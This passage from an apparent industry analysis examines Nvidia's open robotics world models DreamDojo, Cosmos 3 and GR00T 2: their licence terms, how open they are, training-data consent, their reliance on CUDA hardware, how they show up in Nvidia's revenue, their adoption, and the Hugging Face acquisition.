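DreamDojo's licences allow a company to use it commercially, change it, and run it on any maker's chips. The company can't repeat the original training, though, because most of the human video isn't among the published files. Cosmos 3 has looser licence terms, but some of its training data is also unpublished.

Gao and colleagues released DreamDojo's paper on 9 February 2026. Nine days later they added the code for pretraining and post-training, the weights of both model sizes, the GR-1 recordings for post-training, and the test sets. eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics* reports that Nvidia released Cosmos 3's weights, code, datasets and post-training resources together. Nvidia began the GR00T 2 release with data. According to 易, 100,000 hours of human video were public by mid-November, with the rest to follow in December.

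| | DreamDojo | Cosmos 3 | GR00T 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2B and 14B, pretrained and post-trained | Edge, Nano, Super and several specialised versions | Planned for December 2026 |
| Code | Pretraining and post-training | Cosmos Framework | Planned for December 2026 |
| Data | GR-1 recordings and test sets | Synthetic datasets | 100,000 hours of human video |
| Recipes | In the paper and code | Post-training resources | Planned for December 2026 |
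| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code, Nvidia Open Model License for weights | OpenMDW-1.1 for models and code | Not announced by 18 November |

Cosmos 3 is no longer the newest version. Briski included Cosmos 3.5 in the open models she presented in October.

### The terms on DreamDojo

DreamDojo's code is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and changes. Gao and colleagues released the weights under Nvidia's own licence, the NVIDIA Open Model License. The version of 24 October 2025 gives anyone a free, worldwide right to use a model, change it, and sell products that contain it. Developers own the versions they make, and Nvidia claims no ownership of the videos a model generates. The licence has no clause about hardware, so running DreamDojo on AMD's chips would not break it.

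A company's licence ends if it sues anyone for infringing a patent or copyright through the model, even in a counterclaim, or if it removes or weakens a safety guardrail without adding a similar one that suits its own use. Nvidia can also change the terms at any time to comply with laws and regulations, and a company that doesn't accept the new terms has to stop using the model. That is a drawback for a robot maker that wants to build DreamDojo into a product and support it for ten years.

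The licence also gives Nvidia free publicity by requiring anyone who uses an "NVIDIA Cosmos Model" or its output to train another AI model to display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website or in the product's documentation. It defines such a model as any multimodal model released under the licence, which probably includes DreamDojo because it takes in both pictures and actions. If so, a company that trained a fruit-packing policy on DreamDojo's videos would have to credit Nvidia, even if the finished robot contained no Nvidia software or chips.

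### The move to OpenMDW

Nvidia has started to replace its own licence. On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written for AI models. The Foundation announced that Nvidia planned to use it for future releases of Cosmos, GR00T and two other model families. Three days later, Nvidia released Cosmos 3 under the new licence, which covers both the models and the Cosmos Framework code.

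OpenMDW is much shorter than Nvidia's licence. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, a submission on behalf of the Linux Foundation, gives the full text. It allows people to "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", including the weights and any code, documentation and data that come with them. Anyone who passes the materials on has to include the licence and the existing notices. The three licences differ mainly in their conditions:

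| | Apache 2.0 | Nvidia Open Model License | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use and changes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lawsuits that end rights | Patent | Patent or copyright, including counterclaims | Patent or copyright, except in response to a similar lawsuit |
| Removing guardrails | No condition | Ends the licence unless a similar guardrail replaces them | No condition |
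| Credit | Keep notices and state changes | Keep notices; "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" for multimodal models | Keep notices |
| Nvidia can change the terms | No | Yes, to comply with laws and regulations | No |
| Limit to Nvidia hardware | None | None | None |

The exception for counterclaims could matter to a robot maker with its own patents. If a rival sued it, claiming that Cosmos infringes the rival's patents, the robot maker could respond with a similar claim and keep using the model under OpenMDW. Nvidia's older licence would make it lose the right to use the model during the dispute.

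Guardrails are also easier to turn off. In the example code on the *Cosmos 3* model card, they are a setting that developers can switch on or off, and OpenMDW has no penalty for switching them off. This simplifies unusual but legitimate uses, such as simulating accidents to train a robot to avoid them, but it also gives Nvidia less control over misuse.

Catanzaro says one lesson Nvidia has learned from publishing models is that the choice of licence matters. ByteByteGo reports his view that a shared licence makes the models easier to adopt and signals that people may use them freely. A company's lawyers can check OpenMDW once and then approve models that several developers release under it. Easier adoption would help Nvidia whether it mainly wants more buyers or wants people to depend more on its software.

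GR00T's licensing has been slower to change. Dolan counted 19 Nvidia models under OpenMDW-1.1 in August and named Cosmos among the families, but not GR00T. Nvidia still listed GR00T under its own licence and Apache 2.0 on its open-source page that month.

Commercial use of GR00T is fairly recent. NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* presented N1.7 as the release that removed "the licensing barrier" to using GR00T in production. Some of the older data has similar limits, such as the simulated GR00T demonstrations that Purdue RCAC's *PhysicalAI Robotics GR00T Teleop Sim* (2025) lists under a licence that forbids commercial use.

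These limits are hard to explain if Nvidia's main aim from the start was to get robot makers to build products and buy computers for them. Nvidia may have thought the early models weren't ready for products, or it may have used data that it could share only for research. Its terms have since moved closer to what would suit that aim.

GR00T 2 could be the first GR00T model under OpenMDW, if Nvidia follows the plan it announced in May. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had not yet chosen or announced a licence. On 1 December, Nvidia described GR00T 2 as "an open frontier world action model".

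### Whether the models count as open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. According to the OSI's *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), an AI system's terms have to give people the freedom to use, study, modify and share it. The full definition also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it doesn't require the developer to publish all the data.

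DreamDojo's code meets the OSI's standard for open-source software, because Apache 2.0 is an approved licence. Its weights probably don't meet the OSI's definition of open-source AI, because the condition on guardrails limits how people can modify the model and all use has to follow Nvidia's separate Trustworthy AI terms. "Open weights" therefore describes the model better than "open source".

Cosmos 3 does better on using, modifying and sharing, but studying it is more difficult. On its open-source page, NVIDIA argues that a model people can download but not reproduce is "just a licensed black box", and it puts a tick for published data next to both Cosmos 3 and GR00T. The tick for Cosmos 3 is generous, because the datasets NVIDIA released with it are synthetic. They cover areas such as robotics, physics, human motion and driving.

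Cosmos 3 learned largely from real video. If each YouTube sample listed on its model card is one clip, YouTube supplied about 98% of the clips used to train the generator. The card doesn't identify those clips, so nobody outside Nvidia can assemble the same collection. It also lists about 8 million samples from private datasets. An outside team can study how Cosmos 3 works and train it further, but can't rebuild it from the published data.

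The OSI was also reviewing OpenMDW itself. In a message that Fontana (2026) quotes in *For Approval*, McCoy Smith explained that the OSI judges AI licences by both its software definition and its AI definition. Approval would show that the licence grants the necessary freedoms, but it would not make up for missing information about a particular model's training data.

Much of the discussion was about copyright lawsuits. If a filmmaker who uses Cosmos 3 suspects that Nvidia trained it on her videos and sues over this, she loses the right to use the model. Moming Duan, quoted in *For Approval* (Maffulli, 2026), objected that people in her position can't know what they are giving up. A copyright holder can read ordinary software's source code and point to copied lines, but can't do that with a model's weights, which are a huge table of numbers.

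Dolan defended the rule by pointing out that the OSI had already approved a licence with a similar rule, from the library organisation OCLC. That precedent helps with the legal question but doesn't resolve Duan's, because OCLC's licence was written for software that people could inspect. The OSI had not decided on the submission when Open Source For You reported on it in August.

### The human videos

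Gao and colleagues list none of DreamDojo's human videos among the released files. One source of the videos, EgoDex, was already public, but nearly all the hours of footage came from DreamDojo-HV, the crowdsourced collection.

The missing In-lab video might matter more to someone trying to reproduce the results, because those 55 hours alone produced most of the gain in PSNR. They would also be far easier to publish, since the researchers filmed them in their own laboratory and they take up much less space than DreamDojo-HV.

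Nvidia has since opened a different, larger collection called Human-1M. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes it as 100,000 hours of first-person video taken from an internal collection of a million hours. The recordings come with continuous head and hand tracking and text descriptions.

It is unclear whether these hours include DreamDojo-HV. Neither O'Shei nor Docca, who also describes the release, connects the two. DreamDojo-HV had no hand measurements when Gao and colleagues used it, so the original version can't be part of Human-1M. But Nvidia could have added the measurements later, perhaps with software like EgoHand, an Nvidia model mentioned by Docca that reconstructs the 3D movement of hands.

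For most purposes, Human-1M is a good substitute. It has more than twice as many hours as DreamDojo-HV, and in DreamDojo's tests, recorded hand movements worked slightly better than latent actions. A university with enough computing power could train a similar world model on Human-1M and measure how much the additional video helps. The results could not be used to check Gao and colleagues' figures, because the scenes and tasks in Human-1M may be quite different from those in DreamDojo-HV.

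The public hours were also part of GR00T 2's training data, according to Docca. They make up about a quarter of that model's human video. O'Shei sees a "clear commercial boundary" between the public hours, which are enough for outside researchers to train serious models, and the other 900,000 hours, which Nvidia keeps to itself.

It seems odd for Nvidia to give away the finished model but keep most of the video. If it only wanted more robot companies to buy its computers, it would gain by publishing all the video, since processing it takes a lot of computing. Holding video back helps Nvidia stay ahead of other model developers, which suggests that it also cares about having the leading model. But the reason may instead be that Nvidia doesn't have permission to publish the rest, or is still checking it for faces and private information.

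### Collection and consent

People filmed DreamDojo-HV at home, at work and in schools. Head-mounted cameras in these places will also record people who never agreed to take part, such as children, customers and colleagues, along with computer screens and letters on a table. Nvidia doesn't explain on DreamDojo's model card or code page how it recruited or paid the people who filmed, what they agreed to, or how it handled bystanders.

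People who agreed to be filmed for research didn't necessarily agree to have the footage used to train a commercial model that anyone can download. Withdrawing consent is also difficult. A company can delete a video from its dataset, but removing the video's influence from the weights usually means retraining the model, and people who have already downloaded the old weights can keep using them.

The Cosmos 3 model card gives more detail on data checks. Nvidia reviews sources for licensing, origin and compliance with its internal rules, and filters out harmful material such as sexual abuse and graphic violence. But the card doesn't give the origin of Nvidia's private first-person samples. It also describes the public sources as "commercially permissive" without explaining how that applies to the YouTube videos.

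Both of Nvidia's licences leave some legal risk with the models' users. OpenMDW makes them responsible for obtaining "any necessary consents" and for clearing other people's rights. The Nvidia Open Model License requires them to protect Nvidia against claims arising from their use. If a person in a DreamDojo video sued over a robot maker's use of the model, the robot maker might have to cover Nvidia's costs too, even though it had no part in the filming and no way to inspect the video.

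Synthetic video avoids the problem. Nvidia's *PhysicalAI-WorldModel-Synthetic-Digital-Human-Scenes* (2026) contains computer-generated people and places, with no real human subjects or personal information, and Nvidia allows commercial use. But Nvidia describes the dataset as a supplement to real human video, so it evidently doesn't expect synthetic video to replace real video yet.

### What the code needs to run

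The licences don't require Nvidia chips, but the installation instructions do. NVIDIA's *Setup Guide* for Cosmos-Predict2.5, DreamDojo's starting point, requires Linux, an Nvidia graphics chip from the Ampere generation or later, and an Nvidia driver that works with CUDA 12.8.1. The installer offers two versions of CUDA and no alternative to it.

The recommendations for Cosmos 3 in NVIDIA's *Model Matrix* also consist entirely of Nvidia products:

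| Version | Recommended hardware |
|---|---|
| Super | H200, B200 or GB200 |
| Nano | RTX PRO 6000, H100 or B200 |
| Edge | Jetson AGX Orin, Jetson Thor or RTX PRO 6000 |

GR00T's setup makes the same assumption. According to NVIDIA's *A vision-language-action policy adapted on LIBERO Spatial*, the installation script for N1.6 checks the computer for CUDA and, if it's missing, downloads and installs version 12.8.

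These lists show which chips Nvidia supports, but other chips may also be able to run the models. PyTorch, the software framework GR00T uses, also has a version for AMD's chips. To run one of the models on an AMD chip, a developer would install that version, replace any components that work only with CUDA, and check that the results match those on an Nvidia chip. Installing PyTorch is easy, but replacing the components could take anywhere from an afternoon to several months, depending on how many there are and whether AMD has equivalents.

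Cosmos 3's number format shouldn't tie it to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia tested the model only in BF16, a 16-bit format that other companies' chips also support, and doesn't officially support smaller formats. Nvidia designed Nemotron around the fast four-bit arithmetic of its Blackwell chips, so Cosmos 3 is weaker evidence than Nemotron that Nvidia builds models to try out new chip features.

Software can fail on Nvidia's own products too. In *Complete Install Guide*, Sanaullah warns that fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 crashes on an RTX 5090 unless the user applies a patch. The standard installation includes a version of Triton, a tool for writing programs for graphics chips, that doesn't support this card. When the same code fails on an AMD card, the cause may be a similarly ordinary incompatibility.

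Nvidia also can't legally stop others from doing the work, because Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW both allow any developer, including AMD, to adapt the code and publish the result. In a blog post on open world models, Nvidia says OpenMDW lets teams post-train Cosmos "on their own data and hardware". That might mean any maker's hardware, but it could equally mean Nvidia computers that a customer owns rather than rents.

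A company choosing chips mainly needs to know how fast a converted model runs per dollar. The Cosmos 3 card compares Nvidia's graphics chips only with systems that have no graphics chip, so it doesn't help with this. How much slowdown is acceptable depends on the job. The distilled DreamDojo produces 10.81 frames per second on an H100 and its video plays at about ten, so on a chip that ran it 10% slower, the virtual robot would lag behind its operator.

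Policy evaluation is less demanding. The slower, undistilled DreamDojo takes about three minutes and 40 seconds to generate a one-minute video on an H100. A chip half as fast would need a little over seven minutes. A developer who runs the tests overnight might accept that if the chip cost less than half as much.

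## What Nvidia's accounts show about robotics and hardware

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026 and attributed $107.6 billion of it to data centres. The remaining $8.2 billion must have come from Edge Computing, the company's only other division. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, gives the same figure.

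Edge Computing is the division that includes robotics. It grew by 42% in a year, which would be excellent almost anywhere else, but data-centre revenue more than doubled. The figures up to July come from a table by NVIDIA, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter ending | Data centres | Edge Computing | Edge share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 51.2 | 5.8 | 10.2% |
| January 2026 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 8.5% |
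| April 2026 | 75.2 | 6.4 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | 89.0 | 7.2 | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | 8.2 | 7.1% |

Most of Nvidia's Edge Computing division has little to do with robots. It covers devices that run AI agents or physical AI, including personal computers, games consoles, workstations, computers for robots and cars, and AI-RAN base stations, which are mobile-phone network equipment that can also run AI. Nvidia has used the name since the quarter to April 2026. Our World in Data compared the old and new figures and found that Edge Computing is the sum of four earlier categories: Gaming, Professional Visualization, Auto, and OEM & Other.

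The categories that Nvidia later merged into Edge Computing give a rough idea of its makeup. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $592 million from automotive products and $760 million from professional visualization, which includes workstations. The remaining $4.4 billion, or 77%, came from gaming and the OEM category. Even before the merger, Nvidia published no separate figure for robotics. The results had a heading called "Automotive and Robotics", but the only revenue figure under it was for automotive.

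### Where a robot developer's money goes

A separate line for robot computers would still miss the hardware that developers use for training and simulation. By Nvidia's definitions, a robot developer's purchases belong in different places:

| What the developer pays for | Where Nvidia's revenue probably appears |
|---|---|
| Chips rented from a large public cloud, such as Google's | Data centres, "Hyperscale" |
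| Chips rented from a specialised AI cloud, such as CoreWeave | Data centres, "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" |
| A DGX system in the developer's own data centre | Data centres, "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" |
| A workstation for simulation | Edge Computing |
| A Jetson Thor in each robot | Edge Computing |

Nvidia is paid for a rented chip when the cloud company buys it, which may be years before a robot developer rents it. A developer who rents an H100 today may be using one that Nvidia sold in 2023. The rental adds to Nvidia's revenue only if it helps lead the cloud company to order more chips.

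Nvidia doesn't publish what customers do with its data-centre chips. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that the company doesn't even separate training from inference (running a finished model), so it is unlikely to publish a finer split between robots and chatbots soon.

The announcements in the earnings releases don't help much either. In August, NVIDIA (2026) listed the launch of Cosmos 3 under Edge Computing, along with a reference design for a GR00T humanoid. But Cosmos 3 is free, and Nvidia recommends only data-centre chips for its largest version, so any sales that version produces will mostly count as data-centre revenue.

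### Nvidia's estimate of physical AI revenue

Outside Nvidia's formal accounts, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the size of its physical AI business, which includes robotics and autonomous driving. In August 2026 he valued it at almost $10 billion and predicted that it would become Nvidia's next $100 billion business in less than ten years, according to Traderzeitung's *NVIDIA* (2026). Michael Parekh's *Physical AI w/ Nvidia's Long Game in Robots, Cars & More* (2026) cites *The Wall Street Journal* for a figure of about $10 billion a year from robots, cars and drones. That was about 3.3% of the $303 billion Nvidia had earned in the previous four quarters.

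An earlier, smaller estimate put physical AI revenue at more than $6 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, out of a total of $215.9 billion, according to *Physical AI Is Less Than 3% of Nvidia's Revenue*. If both estimates count the same things, physical AI revenue has grown by as much as two-thirds, compared with about 40% for Nvidia as a whole. Both estimates are round numbers, though, and Nvidia can choose what to include in them.

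In Nvidia's old revenue categories, four quarters of automotive revenue at the October 2025 level come to about $2.4 billion. Adding all professional visualization revenue, including workstations sold to film studios and architects, raises the total to only $5.4 billion. The $6 billion estimate therefore almost certainly includes a good deal of data-centre equipment, such as the chips on which carmakers train driving software. It is unclear how much comes from robots. The share could be small, since cars alone may account for most of the $6 billion.

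Nvidia's physical AI business would have to grow about 26% a year to go from $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years. That is slow compared with Nvidia's recent growth, but few businesses sustain such a rate for a decade. Even at $100 billion, physical AI would bring in less in a year than Nvidia now earns in a quarter.

Onboard computers alone are unlikely to bring in $100 billion a year. At an assumed $3,000 each, Nvidia would have to sell about 33 million annually. Computers for self-driving cars may cost more, which would reduce that number, but the forecast makes more sense if a large part of the revenue comes from data centres.

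### One company's purchases

Suppose a company is using Nvidia's free models to develop a robot arm that packs fruit. Assume that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, a Jetson Thor costs $3,000 and an RTX 5090 costs $4,000. The first two prices are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic. The third is a little below the going rate, which PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* put at over $4,000 in 2026.

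The company might need only one $4,000 RTX 5090 for its first experiments. Light fine-tuning of GR00T 2 takes about half an hour on that card, and the distilled DreamDojo also runs on it. Once the company built a second robot, it would spend more on onboard computers than on the card.

Testing policies in DreamDojo wouldn't cost much either. Gao and colleagues' fruit-packing test needed about 1,600 seconds of video per checkpoint, or 16,000 frames at ten frames per second. The undistilled DreamDojo takes about 98 minutes to generate that much video on an H100, so testing thirty checkpoints would take 49 hours and cost about $147.

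This is a bargain for the company, since the same tests on a real robot would take more than 13 hours of packing, plus the time to put the fruit back. But even if 10,000 companies ran these tests every week, their rental bills would total about $76 million a year, which Nvidia now takes in about every hour and a half. Policy evaluation is the use of DreamDojo with the best evidence behind it, but it can't matter much to Nvidia's revenue unless it leads people to build more robots.

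A more ambitious company might post-train the world model for its own arm. Gao and colleagues used 128 H100s for this stage. Assume that one run takes a week:

$$128 \times 168\ \text{hours} = 21{,}504\ \text{chip-hours}$$

At $3 an hour, the run costs $64,512. Developers seldom get everything right the first time, so allow ten runs, for $645,120. Add ten RTX 5090 cards for simulation, at $40,000. The total for development is $685,120, however many robots the company goes on to build:

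| Robots built | Rented H100s | Simulation cards | Jetson Thor computers | Onboard computers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $645,120 | $40,000 | $30,000 | 4% |
| 100 | $645,120 | $40,000 | $300,000 | 30% |
| 1,000 | $645,120 | $40,000 | $3,000,000 | 81% |

The onboard computers start to cost more than everything else combined at 229 robots. That number would be higher if the company trained for longer or bought cheaper computers for its robots. It would be lower if we counted only the money that reaches Nvidia, because a cloud company's rental price also covers electricity, buildings and its own profit. If half the rent ultimately went to Nvidia, the number would be 121 robots.

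So Nvidia's main source of robotics revenue depends on whether the robots sell. Companies building prototypes mostly need computers for development, but once a robot sells well, they need a computer for every unit. This fits Huang's estimate, which seems to include a lot of data-centre equipment at a time when few companies have large fleets of general-purpose robots.

Data centres could also keep earning money from robots after they are built. In Nvidia's toy-assembly test, a reasoning model supervised GR00T 2, and a company might run such a model in a data centre. If each robot used a tenth of an H100 for 2,000 working hours a year, renting that capacity would cost $600 per robot annually. After five years, the company would have spent as much on the rental as on the robot's Jetson.

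The example also leaves out the largest expense, pretraining, because Nvidia has already paid for it. Gao and colleagues pretrained DreamDojo on 256 H100s, which would cost $18,432 a day at the assumed price. Every company that downloads the model instead of training its own saves that money, some of which would have gone to Nvidia. The free model therefore reduces data-centre sales per project, and Nvidia needs additional projects to make up the difference.

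Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's copy of the company's announcement, *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). If a Chinese robot maker like Unitree can't buy Nvidia's chips for training, it might train on Chinese chips and pay Nvidia only for the Jetson computer in each humanoid. Free models can still help Nvidia make those sales.

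### Research spending

Nvidia reports spending $7.05 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. Revenue grew faster, so research and development fell from 9.2% of revenue to 7.3%. Over six months, Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development.

Nvidia's accounts don't separate work on models from work on chips. The only guide to its spending on models is the reported budget for open-weight models, which averages $5.2 billion a year. If Nvidia counts all of that as research and development, it makes up about 18% of the company's R&D spending at the current annual rate, a substantial share.

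It's possible to work out roughly what the models have to achieve to pay for themselves. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. To cover $5.2 billion, it needs

$$\frac{5.2}{0.75} \approx 6.9$$

billion dollars of additional sales a year. That is almost 70% of the whole physical AI business as Huang estimated it, so the robot models could hardly justify the full budget at present. They don't have to, because the budget also pays for Nemotron and other language models. Compared with Nvidia's total revenue of about $362 billion over the last four quarters, $6.9 billion is less than 2%.

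### What Nvidia tells investors about open models

NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it must file with the US financial regulator, covers the year to 25 January 2026. In it, NVIDIA writes that it has been releasing its open Nemotron and Cosmos models faster "in support of market development".

Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in such a filing, so the phrase is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview. The phrase supports Catanzaro's argument that open models create buyers. But it is vague enough to fit the argument about dependence too, since a company can develop a market while making sure that customers there need its products.

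In another passage, in a copy of the filing on Hugging Face, Nvidia describes its physical AI products as "an end-to-end platform". The open models appear between data-centre infrastructure on one side and systems, onboard computing modules and software on the other. Nvidia therefore presents the models to investors as one part of a set, most of which it sells.

Nvidia also acknowledges in its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* that demand for its products could fall if customers run open-source AI on competitors' platforms. Free models could help a rival in this way, as in the earlier example of new projects that buy its chips.

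Lawyers encourage companies to disclose every risk they can think of, so we can't tell from the passage how worried Nvidia is. But it is some evidence that Nvidia cares which chips its open models run on. The company has a financial interest in making them work best on its own, whether or not it hinders the alternatives.

### Sales to smaller customers

If Nvidia's open models are a hedge against large customers, those customers' share of revenue should fall, and at first sight it has. Hyperscale, which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, brought in $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 56% of data-centre revenue, down from 69% a year earlier. Revenue from all other data-centre customers nearly tripled, to $47.5 billion.

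But these other customers aren't necessarily small. They include specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which can rent their chips to the same few AI laboratories. According to the October results, Anthropic is getting more access to Nvidia's systems through cloud providers. An order from a cloud company that serves Anthropic would count towards this group if the company isn't one of the big public clouds, but it wouldn't spread demand among thousands of businesses.

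The groups' shares also depend on how Nvidia classifies individual companies. In the quarter to July, Nvidia moved one company into Hyperscale because its business model had changed, and recalculated the earlier figures. This raised Hyperscale's share for October 2025 from 59% to 69%. The difference, more than nine percentage points, is equal to most of the decline to 56% over the following year. That decline is real, since the 69% and the 56% use the same classification, but it is little evidence about robot makers or anyone else who started with a free model.

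### Whether free models led to sales

Edge Computing's revenue rose by about $1 billion in the quarter to October 2026, soon after Nvidia released Cosmos 3 Edge, but the release may not have caused the rise. The division also sells graphics cards, workstations and car computers, and a good season for games could easily produce a rise of that size. Robot makers were buying Jetson computers before Cosmos existed, and some would have bought more in 2026 anyway.

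The effect would be even harder to find in data-centre revenue. If the open models brought in just enough to pay for themselves, they would add about $1.7 billion a quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, or $3.9 billion, so the difference between the models breaking even and bringing in nothing would fall within the forecast's margin of error.

If Nvidia published how many Jetson Thor computers it sells each quarter, outsiders could compare sales before and after a major release. They would still need to know which buyers use GR00T or Cosmos, and whether similar companies that use other models buy fewer Nvidia computers. Nvidia may have some of this information from its dealings with robot makers, but none of it is in the revenue figures.

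## Who uses the models, and the Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia's revenue figures don't show which customers started with a free model, but evidence of who uses the models, and for what, can partly make up for that. Developers get DreamDojo, Cosmos and GR00T mainly from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that Nvidia has agreed to buy, so the site's download counts are the obvious evidence to check first.

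### Why downloads overstate use

A download count shows how many times a model's files were requested, but not who requested them or whether those people ran the model.

Suppose three teams download GR00T from Hugging Face in the same month. One runs automated tests of its code 20 times a day and downloads the model each time, which adds 600 downloads in 30 days. Another downloads it once, can't get it working on its graphics card and gives up. The third downloads it once and copies it to 1,000 robots. Of the 602 downloads, only the third team's matters much to Nvidia's sales.

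Adding up the counts for a whole family of models exaggerates the number of users further. DreamDojo comes in two sizes, each in pretrained and post-trained versions, so a researcher who tries them all is counted at least four times. Cosmos has even more versions.

Download counts can still show a trend. If downloads of GR00T doubled in a month while those of rival policies stayed flat, interest in it would probably have grown. But the counts wouldn't show how many of the new users had bought a Jetson.

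### Research built on the models

Research papers are better evidence because researchers have to describe which model they ran and what they did with it. These works from 2026 all used DreamDojo or Cosmos:

| Work | Nvidia model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *DreamAvoid* | DreamDojo, distilled version | Choosing among a policy's possible movements |
| *WorldOracle* | DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 Nano | Comparing world models over long tasks |
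| Liao and colleagues | DreamDojo and Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Comparison with their own model |
| *WorldArena* | DreamDojo and Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Public leaderboard |
| RynnWorld-Latent | Cosmos3-Edge | Starting point for a new world model |

Researchers mostly compare other models with DreamDojo. Only *DreamAvoid* uses it as a tool, for the kind of planning that Gao and colleagues had tried with fruit. Alibaba's researchers used its test sets but built RynnWorld-Latent on a newer Nvidia model. If other teams do the same, DreamDojo's test sets and training method may stay in use longer than its weights.

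There is no sign yet of a commercial product built on DreamDojo, though one could be hard to spot. A robot maker that tests its policies in DreamDojo has no reason to announce it, and the robots it sells wouldn't contain the model.

Nvidia's older licence requires a credit to Cosmos, which makes some commercial use visible. Nvidia dropped this requirement for Cosmos 3, making things simpler for users but removing one of the few public signs of adoption.

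### The companies Nvidia names

More than 20 Japanese companies said in July 2026 that they intended to join the Cosmos Coalition, the group Nvidia announced with Cosmos 3. According to SiliconANGLE, they include the industrial robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa Electric and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, as well as Hitachi, NEC, Sony and Honda's research arm. Stating an intention to join commits a company to little, so the list is weak evidence that these companies run Cosmos on any robot.

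A few companies have described actual projects. Most of the ones below come from the same announcement, and Agile Robots' humanoid is the one planned for early 2027:

| Company | Project | Nvidia products named | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu, with FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki | A shared platform for controlling robots | Not given | Development |
| SoftBank | A platform for developing physical AI | Cosmos, Omniverse and Isaac Sim | Development |
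| Enactic | Robots for elder care | GR00T | Development |
| Telexistence | Automation for shops | Not specified | Unclear |
| Agile Robots | A humanoid for researchers | GR00T and Jetson Thor | Planned product |
| Groove X | LOVOT companion robots | Jetson | Deployment |

The only clear case of deployment is Groove X's LOVOT robot, and it involves a computer that Nvidia sells rather than a model it gives away. Groove X began selling LOVOT in 2019, years before Cosmos existed, so the free models can't be the reason it makes the robot.

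Enactic is closer to the kind of user Nvidia needs if free models are to create buyers. It is fine-tuning GR00T for its own robot, and every robot it sells will need an onboard computer. But fine-tuning is an early step, and many robots that get that far never reach a customer's home.

In the largest chip project announced in Japan that week, a company called Noetra will build a data centre with government backing and 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin graphics chips. Noetra will use it to develop open models that handle several kinds of data. The project had no stated connection to Cosmos or GR00T. Open models can evidently go together with very large purchases of Nvidia hardware, though in this case the models won't be Nvidia's.

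The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists 11 companies and two universities as partners, including Siemens, Bosch Research, Skild AI, Flexion and RLWRLD. The list covers both products, so a partner could be using only Isaac Lab, the simulation software. Skild AI, for instance, develops its own general-purpose robot model and may have little use for Nvidia's.

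The list dates from 9 November, when Nvidia hadn't yet published GR00T 2's weights. Any partner already using the model must have had early access, so most of them were probably still testing it. RLWRLD also has a reason to be on good terms with Nvidia, which plans to invest in it.

Both articles report Nvidia's own announcements, so neither independently confirms them. The RynnWorld-Latent paper is more convincing because it comes from Alibaba, which competes with Nvidia in open models and had no need to flatter it. For GR00T, a customer's count of the robots running the policy and the hours they worked would be far more useful than another list of partners.

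### Alternatives to Nvidia's models

Developers can also choose models from other companies. Physical Intelligence, an American startup, has published the weights and code of π0.5, the policy that Nvidia used for comparison in its Cosmos 3 report. Black Forest Labs has FLUX 3 Action, and Alibaba has the Qwen and Wan models that Nvidia used in Cosmos 3.

Developers have alternatives to DreamDojo. The code for IRASim and Ctrl-World is public, and *WorldOracle* found that IRASim did better than DreamDojo over full episodes. Developers could also adapt Cosmos or Wan directly.

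Google's models are harder to use as replacements. Its Genie world models generate places that a user can move around in, but Google has not released the weights. Before using a world model to test a robot policy, a developer has to post-train the model for that robot. Without the weights, developers can do this only if Google offers post-training as a service.

Robot makers can replace Nvidia's models more easily than its chips, so a company that switches from GR00T to an open rival may keep buying Nvidia hardware. Physical Intelligence's instructions for running π0.5, one such rival, call for an Nvidia graphics card. Google designs its own chips, but developers can't download its Genie model and run it on them.

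This weakens the argument that Nvidia needs its own models to keep developers dependent on it. Researchers already write most open robot software for Nvidia's chips, whoever makes the model. Nvidia's models may strengthen that existing habit.

### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Jensen Huang gave the price as $12,930,300,000 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). The figure is presumably a joke, since the hugging-face emoji is character number 129,303 in Unicode, the standard list of characters. About $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion will be used to retain employees.

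Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and holds over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Huang calls Nvidia the largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets, though these are only about 0.02% of the site's models and 0.05% of its datasets.

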